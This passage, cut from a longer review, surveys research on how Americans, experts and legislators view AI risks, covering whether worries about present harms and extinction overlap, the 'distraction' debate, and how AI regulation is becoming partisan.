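All 16 concerns correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variance. These two results are nearly the same fact, because if 16 answers all correlated at 0.48, the first factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or about 51%, of the variance. Travis M. presents them as two tests that both point to a general level of concern.

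Some of the overlap may come from how people use rating scales. If a fifth of the differences between people's answers to each question came from a habit of choosing high or low numbers, the average correlation between the worries themselves would be about 0.35. That would still be evidence of a general worry, but a weaker one.

The last column of the table is better evidence for separate causes. Conservatives were less concerned about inequality and discrimination, which also divide left and right when AI isn't involved, but were not clearly less concerned about superintelligence. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these links, because in a sample of this size fewer than one of the 192 possible correlations (12 traits by 16 concerns) should pass 0.15 by luck. But the 0.15 cutoff exaggerates the contrasts, since a correlation of 0.16 appears in the table and one of 0.14 doesn't.

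### Thinking a catastrophe likely and worrying about it

In experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found two factors instead of one, with answers about existential risks loading on one and answers about immediate risks on the other. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Clearer Thinking's single factor, because two factors can be closely correlated. The studies also asked different questions. Clearer Thinking asked how concerned people were, while Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Someone can be uneasy about everything to do with AI and still think job losses are far more likely than extinction.

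People can also think extinction likely without treating it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters held the first view without naming AI, only about 2% did both. That means roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. (These shares are rough because the published figures are rounded.)

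The question's wording also affects whether catastrophe seems a major or minor worry. Of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's four statements, respondents in both countries agreed most with the one saying unchecked AI "could" threaten humanity's existence, with an average of 5.48 in the United States. A person can agree with that while thinking the chance is tiny. But when Clearer Thinking asked about concern, superintelligence ranked 13th of 16.

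### Four groups of Americans

The latent class study by Rafe and colleagues identified four groups among 5,255 people in an August 2024 Pew survey, based on their answers to nine questions. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. The other three asked whether they were excited or concerned about AI, whether they would trust it with important decisions and whether regulation had gone far enough.

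| Group | Share | Usual answer on the six concerns | More likely to belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | often "not too" or "not at all" concerned | men, people under 50, Hispanic people |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" | people who supported neither party, men (slightly) |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" | comparison group |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" | Black people, Republicans (slightly), people under 65 |

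Rafe and colleagues compared the odds of belonging to each group with the odds of being a Concerned Pragmatist. Men had 1.96 times women's odds of being in the AI Ambivalent group. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those over 65 had half the odds of being in that group and 30% lower odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the Extreme Alarm group, and Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats. Ideology was weakly linked to being in the Extreme Alarm group, but the direction is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which end of the scale is conservative. Education made no clear difference. Together, these traits predicted group membership poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of explained variance) of 0.025.

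The paper's results look more like a single line from calm to worried, although it concludes that Americans form distinct groups. On all six concerns, the usual answer rises one step on the response scale from each group to the next. If these worries were separate, at least one group would have been, say, extremely concerned about jobs but relaxed about privacy, and none of the four fits that description.

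Two technical results also suggest that the analysis cut a continuous range of worry into four groups. Within the groups, answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still correlated more than the model allows. The statistical fit also kept improving as the researchers added groups, up to the seven they tried. They chose four partly because adding a fifth produced a group with only 1.5% of the sample.

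The study shows that Americans who worry about one present harm usually worry about the others. It doesn't show whether the same people worry about catastrophe, because all six concerns are present harms.

### Whether the same traits predict both

Left-right identity predicts worry about some present harms but not others. YouGov found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on human extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found party gaps of 4 to 21 points across areas of life, and its gap on jobs was close to YouGov's gap on extinction. So how much a worry divides left and right seems to depend more on its subject than on whether the danger is present or catastrophic. However, this comparison uses different pollsters, and YouGov's gap is by ideology while Annenberg's are by party.

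Uğur and Dursun found that women were more afraid of a machine rebellion and men were more afraid of job losses, which is some of the best evidence that present harms and catastrophic risk worry different people. But Clearer Thinking found no clear gender difference in concern about either jobs or superintelligence, although being a woman and being more spiritual were the only two traits that clearly predicted higher overall concern.

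The results for religion are also mixed. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who were more religious were more concerned about relationships with AI, but not clearly more concerned about superintelligence. The concern about relationships fits an objection to machines in human roles. Spiritual people were more concerned about both. Travis M. hesitates to explain the difference because "spirituality" is a vague term, but suggests that it may reflect an interest in moral or existential questions.

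Education is largely unrelated to either kind of worry in the Clearer Thinking data. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found that more educated Americans were more supportive of developing AI and more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, but reported no clear link between education and concern.

Younger adults seem to worry more than older adults about both present harms and catastrophic risk. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of those 65 and over. An earlier YouGov poll found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI causing human extinction. Clearer Thinking found no clear link between age and any of the concerns it measured, but its sample was much smaller.

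Using AI is linked much more strongly to people's overall view of it than to some specific worries. The table shows the share of Americans in Annenberg's summer survey who expected AI to have a negative impact, by how often they had used it in the past month.

| Expected negative impact on | Never used it | Used it once, twice or a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
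| The country overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

In the Annenberg survey, frequent AI users were far less pessimistic than non-users about the country and education, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. If a single general worry explained every answer, the two groups should differ on every question. Annenberg didn't ask about catastrophe, but Haslberger and colleagues did in their ChatGPT experiment. They found that using AI lowered people's fear for humanity without raising their fear for their own jobs.

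The largest gap in the research is trust in institutions. No study seems to have tested whether trust in government, companies or scientists predicts fear of present harms and fear of catastrophe equally well in the same sample. Clearer Thinking didn't measure trust or AI use, and Rafe and colleagues used trust in AI to form their groups, so they couldn't also test it as a predictor.

The evidence so far partly fits both hypotheses. How much people worry about AI in general accounts for a good part of their answers about any one danger. Particular worries also have their own predictors, which often reflect people's existing views on the issue involved, such as inequality.

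Even if some people worry mostly about catastrophe, they don't seem to form a large demographic group. In a study for groups that want to mobilize the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children worked best and messages about extinction worst, whatever the audience's demographics.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

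If people had a limited capacity to worry about AI, more fear of extinction would leave them less concerned about bias or job loss. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others complain that institutions give future risks too much attention. AlgorithmWatch, for example, objects that ideas about superintelligence receive "outsized resources".

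Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about individuals in three experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*.

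The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The p-values account for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
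| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of those harms, which didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People also still considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

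These ratings are a weak test of whether catastrophic risk distracts people from present harms, because participants could give every danger a high rating, while a legislator with limited time for AI has to choose among them. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

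The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that learning about one danger tends to make people more worried about others. The first experiment supports this, but the later increases were too uncertain to be strong evidence. The results are equally consistent with existential-risk headlines having no effect on other worries.

The post also quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. Narayanan distinguishes between distraction of individuals and distraction of the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thinks the second hasn't happened either, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)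 treats the question of institutional distraction as still open, because opinion experiments don't measure funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment. To support it, critics would have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment drew attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

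Talk of bias and job loss could also distract people from the risk of extinction. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the paper's conclusion doesn't cover this. The experiments could test it, since some participants read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones, but in their text Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. They have published their data, so other researchers could run the test.

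## How political elites, experts and the public differ

Most people can go years without forming an opinion on AI regulation, but legislators have to vote on it. Officeholders, party leaders and senior officials also know better than most citizens which opinions their side usually holds. Left-right identity might therefore shape political elites' views on AI before it shapes the public's. AI experts and high-status citizens need to be considered separately, because few of them hold office or answer to a party.

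### Constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in a 1964 essay that politically engaged people hold opinions in packages. A legislator who wants lower taxes probably also opposes gun control, although neither opinion implies the other. Converse used the word "constraint" for the degree to which knowing one of a person's opinions helps to predict the rest. Answers on different domestic issues correlated at about 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958, but at only 0.23 among the public. (Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that vague survey questions make citizens' opinions look more loosely connected than they are.)

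A new technology doesn't belong to either side's package at first. Someone has to connect it to an older dispute, such as how far government should regulate business. Suppose legislators and citizens make that connection equally strongly, so that in both groups opinions on regulating AI correlate at 0.60 with opinions on regulating business. Opinions on regulating business correlate with left-right identity at 0.80 among legislators and 0.30 among citizens. If ideology affects views on AI only through that older opinion, the correlations multiply:

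legislators: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, or 23% of the differences explained

citizens: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 3% of the differences explained

Legislators are therefore likely to mostly agree about AI across party lines until someone connects it to an older dispute. They are then likely to divide over the uses of AI involved in that dispute, and more sharply than their voters do.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

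The fullest evidence comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, who emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The last column of the table uses the formula applied earlier to party gaps among voters.

| Legislator's view | Democrats | Republicans | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 0.5% |
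| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 0.9% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 0.3% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 8.4% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 12% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 13% |

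This is close to what the argument from constraint predicts. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about AI's risks in general and about products with no history of party conflict. They disagreed about the police, the military and the size of government. Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of giving government more expertise in AI and thought it much more important to listen to private companies.

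The sample is too small to show that the parties agreed on anything, though. It contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 6-point gap on social and ethical risks has a margin of error of about 16 points. The gaps on policing and weapons are much more reliable because they are about twice their margins of error.

Fewer than 2% of the legislators took part. The sample resembled all state legislators in sex, chamber and years in office, but respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, because the invitation said the survey was about AI policy. Staff could also answer on a legislator's behalf.

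Jacobson and colleagues came closest to measuring constraint. They looked for the main dimensions underlying 12 of the questions, using the 91 legislators who had answered all of them. One dimension, which ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, accounted for 53.9% of the variation. Party was only weakly related to this dimension and fell mostly on a separate one that accounted for 21%. A legislator who worried about AI's ethical risks was therefore likely to want regulation soon, whatever their party.

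This is constraint among opinions about AI. Converse was interested in constraint across different issues, which this survey could not measure because it asked only about AI. Legislators' opinions were not clearly more coherent than the public's. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a single factor also accounted for about half the variation in ordinary Americans' concerns, although the questions in that survey were more similar to one another than those legislators answered.

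### How a bill about AI turns partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI laws through hearings and votes. They identify four features of a bill that can trigger partisan conflict:

- problem definitions, or what legislators say is wrong
- policy tools, or what the law would make people do
- stakeholders, or who lobbies and testifies
- the policy area in which the bill is placed, such as criminal justice or education, each with its own lobbies and old quarrels.

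In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that courts use to judge how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The original version required proof that such tools were free of bias. One representative denied that the tools took race or nationality into account. A spokesman for defense attorneys said that bias in algorithms was only theoretical, unlike the bail system's unfairness to poor defendants. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public needed to see inside the "black box". The amended bill gave the public access to documents about the tools, with no exception for trade secrets, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

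The American Bail Coalition, an industry group, had helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members insure bail, so they lose business when courts release defendants without it. Republicans who usually listen to business therefore heard an established industry asking for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which helped turn a bill about criminal justice into one about how government uses AI.

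Illinois is an example of how a change of policy tool can weaken bipartisan support. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. It applied to employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called the reporting a burden on small businesses.

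Colorado passed its two laws only a year apart. In 2021 the legislature debated whether insurers' use of AI discriminated against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

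The 2022 bill stopped police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems until the state had rules for them. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition. An association of police chiefs, whose members would use the technology, favored a pause. This time the Republicans split, and some who had opposed the insurance bill voted yes.

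How strict a law was can't explain these votes by itself, since the facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, which only required insurers to test their systems and report the results. But four laws are too few to show which trigger matters most. The insurance bill had several at once: a dispute about racial discrimination, a united industry, and a policy area where the parties already disagreed.

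Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping", and it may only postpone conflict. They suggest that Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step, while Republicans accepted them partly to head off stronger ones. If so, the unanimous votes concealed a disagreement. The study covers only bills that became law, so if partisan conflict killed other AI bills, early policymaking was less cooperative than these cases suggest.

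### Local officials and Congress since 2022

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI among Republican officials rose from 43% to 68% after ChatGPT appeared. Chance is unlikely to explain this 25-point rise, since it would rarely produce a change of more than 11 points even if each survey had included only 150 Republicans. As with voters in the Annenberg surveys, party mattered more for the policies officials wanted than for the effects they expected AI to have.

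Under a simple version of the argument from constraint, officials would instead have divided as AI became more prominent. Perhaps neither national party had a clear position for them to adopt in 2023. Many local officials also run without a party label and deal with local matters, such as road repair, more often than with national disputes.

Members of Congress are now much more divided by party. In 2026 the news outlet NOTUS collected public statements and bills from 256 members and sorted the members into generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. By the formula used above, party explains more than 20% of the differences in who is critical and about 30% of the differences in who is positive. Among voters, the widest party gaps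 in September 2026 explained about 6% of the differences in views.

Part of that contrast comes from the method. A journalist made the judgments and usually counted sponsors of AI safeguards as critical, so the categories measure support for regulation as well as worry about AI. Members of Congress also choose their public statements with their party in mind, while survey respondents answer in private. But the 45-point gap in Congress is about twice the gap Annenberg found among voters on regulation, which is the fairest comparison. Congress is therefore probably more divided by party than the public.

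It is harder to show that Congress divided before voters did. NOTUS has no comparable database for earlier years, and voters had already split on regulation by spring 2026. Members' recollections suggest the change in Congress was recent. In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 members from each party to an AI task force, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that President Trump's hands-off approach then "really set things back in Congress".

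### Disagreements within the parties

Politicians' disputes over AI don't always divide left from right. House Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted it down in summer 2025. Tech Brew described a growing split between populist Republicans and the party's Silicon Valley wing. Republican Senator Josh Hawley is among the best-known critics of AI in Congress.

Republicans also disagree about who should make the rules. In December 2025 Trump warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later Fortune (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating it, though less broadly than they had once attempted. Republicans sponsored some of the state bills. Joseph (2026) lists an Ohio bill to license independent organizations that verify how companies reduce AI risks, and a South Carolina bill on AI that oversees critical infrastructure. According to Michigan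 Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026), legislators in most states want to regulate AI and curb data centers.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on an anonymous poll of Ohio legislators in March 2026, which is rare evidence of this disagreement. Among Republicans, 40% wanted states to regulate AI, 28% preferred the federal government, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation. State regulation was their most popular choice, although the president had warned against it. Among Democrats, 73% preferred federal regulation and 7% state regulation, even though Democrats in Congress have sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws.

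Only 40 legislators answered. The percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat's answer would shift that party's figures by almost 7 points. The measured gap on federal regulation is 45 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 74 points.

Congressional aides don't seem to want a single regulator. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of those surveyed supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. The institute opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws, so it had a reason to publicize that answer.

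Democrats in Congress are less united than Republicans on AI. When NOTUS asked members whether it had classified their views correctly, it moved a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed after objections to the critical label. Without those changes, about two-thirds of Democrats would have counted as critical. Only one Republican asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. A Brookings Institution researcher told NOTUS that AI companies' election spending affects members of Congress, and some Democrats share Republicans' fear of falling behind China. A Democrat who wants strong rules for chatbots may still not want to be known for opposing AI.

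### AI experts and high-status citizens

The issue that divides experts from the public is quite different from the one that divides the parties. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed and compared 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people living in the United States who had presented or published at AI conferences. They conducted both surveys in the second half of 2024.

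| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
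| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

If experts and the public were equally large groups, being an expert would explain about 15% of the differences in who is mainly concerned about AI. That is more than any party gap among voters explains. Being an expert would explain almost none of the differences in views on regulation. Experts expect AI to do much more good than the public does, but they trust companies and government only slightly more. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine may also want the government to check that it works.

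Experts may be optimistic for reasons other than their knowledge of AI. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, and many experts earn their living from it. Pew Research Center found that 63% of experts at companies expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. University experts were also much less likely to have confidence in companies.

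The gap between male and female experts was even larger, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive impact. Since 56% of all the experts were positive, those figures imply that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, about 50% would have been positive, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the 39-point gap with the public. Pew could not weight the expert sample because nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession, and the results describe only those who replied.

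Experts and the public disagree about some kinds of regulation. In the 2024 survey on AI with subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should regulate such systems now. On a scale from −2 to +2, the public averaged 0.81 and AI researchers −0.09. Researchers were just as neutral about waiting until such systems exist or are close (−0.10). But they disagreed more strongly than the public with never regulating them (−1.17 compared with −0.99), so they seem unsure about timing rather than opposed to regulation. Many may also have thought the systems too hypothetical to regulate.

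Experts and the public differ on how governments should respond to AI's effects on the economy. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a forecasting study that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining. The public favored that too, but also supported broader measures, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Experts and the public also differ on how fast people will adopt AI. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that experts expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

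*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the seven-country experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but favored government over technology firms more strongly. Most of these high-status citizens have no influence over policy, so their answers are not a guide to what legislators think.

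### How well officials represent their voters

Voters in both parties want more regulation than Congress has passed. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports a February 2026 national survey of 2,509 adults in which 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Similar shares (82% and 78%) wanted AI programs to pass a government test before being used for important decisions, such as those about hiring or health insurance claims. In later surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, at least 66% of Republicans in each state and district supported the agency.

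Republican politicians seem further from their voters than Democratic politicians are from theirs. Most Republicans in Congress favor light regulation, and only 38% of the Republican state legislators in the 2021–22 survey wanted formal government regulation. There is some gap among Democrats too, since most Democratic voters want more regulation but some Democratic politicians asked NOTUS not to call them critical.

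The size of the mismatch is uncertain because support depends on the question asked. The Program for Public Consultation used opt-in panels and tested policies that had already won support from both parties in its earlier surveys. It found that 78% of Republicans favored an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, yet most Republicans in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to regulate AI independently. When Annenberg asked about regulation in general, the Republican majority in favor was also much smaller than the 79% who supported an agency.

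The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that respondents in competitive states and districts estimated, on average, that federal officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35% of the time. That figure covers all policy, not just AI, and measures people's perceptions rather than how often officials actually side with the public. On the proposed moratorium, for example, the Senate voted almost unanimously for the position that most voters in both parties held.

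A proper test would ask legislators and their constituents the same question about AI, then compare their answers district by district. Voter data exist for the 28 congressional districts, but legislators' answers are harder to get because most legislators don't respond to surveys. Their recorded votes could substitute for survey answers. However, Congress has held few votes on AI regulation, and a member who votes against a bill may object to only one clause.

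## Why public opinion on AI risk has been slow to divide into left and right

Americans disagree by party about most subjects in the news, but they were slower to do so about AI, for at least four possible reasons. Conservatives may tend to have some traits that raise worry about AI and others that lower it. Party leaders may have said too little about AI, or contradicted one another too often, for voters to follow them. Voters may not think of AI as either party's issue. The word "AI" may also cover too many separate disputes for there to be one left-wing position and one right-wing position.

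### Predictors that cancel out

Conservatives tend to be more religious than liberals and to have more faith in markets. If religious people worry more about AI and market-minded people worry less, conservatives could end up exactly as worried as liberals. In an invented example, conservatism correlates at 0.4 with religiosity and at 0.4 with market values. One standard deviation more religiosity raises AI concern by 0.2 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more belief in markets lowers it by 0.2. The net link between conservatism and concern is

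0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.08 − 0.08 = 0

Conservatism explains none of the differences in concern about AI risk here, but religiosity and market values together explain nearly 7% of them, assuming the two are related only through conservatism.

A researcher could detect this by controlling for one trait at a time. In the example, conservatives are less worried than liberals when religiosity is held fixed (β = −0.08) and more worried when market values are held fixed (β = 0.08). Controlling for both hides the pattern again. Palm and colleagues (2024) included both religiosity and support for free innovation in their survey model and found no clear link between party and concern. That result would appear whether the two influences canceled or neither existed.

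The observed links between worry about AI and religion or market-minded views look too weak to hide a large divide between left and right. Religious Americans were only somewhat more worried in that survey. The evidence that market-minded people worry less is thin, and in the seven-country study they saw slightly more risk. Two opposite influences would also stay equal only by coincidence.

Cancellation could explain how a gap opens without anyone's values changing. If the effect of market values in the example doubled to −0.4, perhaps because people began to see AI rules as a threat to business, the link with conservatism would move from zero to −0.08. But the September 2026 gap on the pace of AI development implies a correlation of about 0.23, so something else must have contributed.

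Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment that could test the idea more directly. Participants reflect on an economic or cultural group they belong to, or on neither, then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. If economic and cultural loyalties pull conservatives in opposite directions, their answers should differ depending on which kind of group they reflected on. However, with 600 to 800 participants, the study can reliably detect a difference between identity groups' reactions only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation, much larger than most links in this field.

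### How cues reach voters

An elite cue is a signal from a party or leader that shows supporters which position is theirs. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives an influential account of how such signals spread. People who follow politics closely hear most political messages and know which side each one comes from, so they reject those from their opponents. People who pay little attention hear few messages, but they often accept those because they don't notice any conflict with their other loyalties. In polls, people answer based on whatever considerations come to mind.

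Suppose Democratic leaders warn about AI and Republican leaders play down the danger. In this invented case, an attentive voter has an 80% chance of hearing each message. She has a 50% chance of accepting it if it comes from her own party and a 10% chance if it comes from the other. For an inattentive voter, the figures are 20%, 50% and 40%. The net share of voters who move toward their own party's position is

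attentive: 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 32%

inattentive: 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 2%

Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions, which opens a gap of 64 points among attentive voters and 4 points among the rest. If Republican leaders warn as often as they reassure, their messages cancel out and the gap among attentive voters shrinks to 32 points. If leaders of both parties warn about AI, attentive voters in both parties become more worried and no gap opens.

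For AI, the theory predicts that leaders will divide first, then the voters who follow politics most closely, and then everyone else. Congress does seem more divided than the public. A better test would compare the party gap among attentive voters with the gap among inattentive ones, but pollsters rarely publish that comparison. The closest figures come from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), an early October survey in which 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. These figures don't show whether active news consumers are more divided by party.

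Until recently, parties gave voters few cues about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or in parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. Voters who did hear from politicians heard conflicting messages, even within one party. Republicans who wanted to follow their party could have followed either Senator Josh Hawley, who called AI "against the working man", or President Trump's adviser David Sacks. When the Institute for Family Studies tested anonymous quotations from both men, voters were more likely to agree with Hawley's (44%) than with Sacks's.

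### Why politicians had little reason to speak

Battiston and colleagues also tested what politicians would gain by taking a side. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

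| Statement | Change in support for intervention (points) | Change in willingness to sign any petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | not significant |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed opinions in the expected directions, but none of them made people more eager to act. The optimistic and balanced statements made the balanced petition more popular relative to the other two. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. In a smaller follow-up survey about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

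Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces political mobilization, which may be why parties avoid the subject. That overstates the result, because the pessimistic statement did not reduce mobilization. A politician who campaigned against AI would have won some people over to regulation without that loss. The statements also carried no party label, so the results show how voters react to an argument about AI, but not how they react when they learn that it comes from the other party.

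### Experiments with party labels

The Institute for Family Studies asked American voters whether learning one of the AI positions of their district's Democratic or Republican candidate would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The survey chose the candidate's party and position at random. Trump voters favored Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favored Democratic candidates who would do the same. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral toward candidates who, like Trump, wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against them.

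This experiment measured how a candidate's position changes people's opinion of the candidate, whereas cue-taking is when people adopt a position because a politician they support holds it. But if Republicans had adopted the president's position on state laws, they should have favored candidates who shared it.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of linking an AI chatbot to a political party. They asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot's training data favored the opposing party, and some of these also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The strongest version of the message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. It also lowered general trust in AI chatbots, but only by 0.10 standard deviations.

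The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, so a partisan fight over AI won't necessarily divide opinion by party. If Republicans hear that chatbots are "woke" and Democrats hear that Altman is close to Trump, both may trust AI less, and a poll would show no gap between them.

Party cues are also weaker in the news than in most experiments. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) compared 70 real articles about political proposals with versions that had the party cues removed. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Real articles contain more policy detail than a typical experiment, and their cues are often subtle or ambiguous. Cues also don't stop people from listening to arguments. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 issues and found that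 arguments and evidence persuaded partisans just as well when their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. A well-argued warning about AI might therefore still persuade Republicans after Trump has dismissed it.

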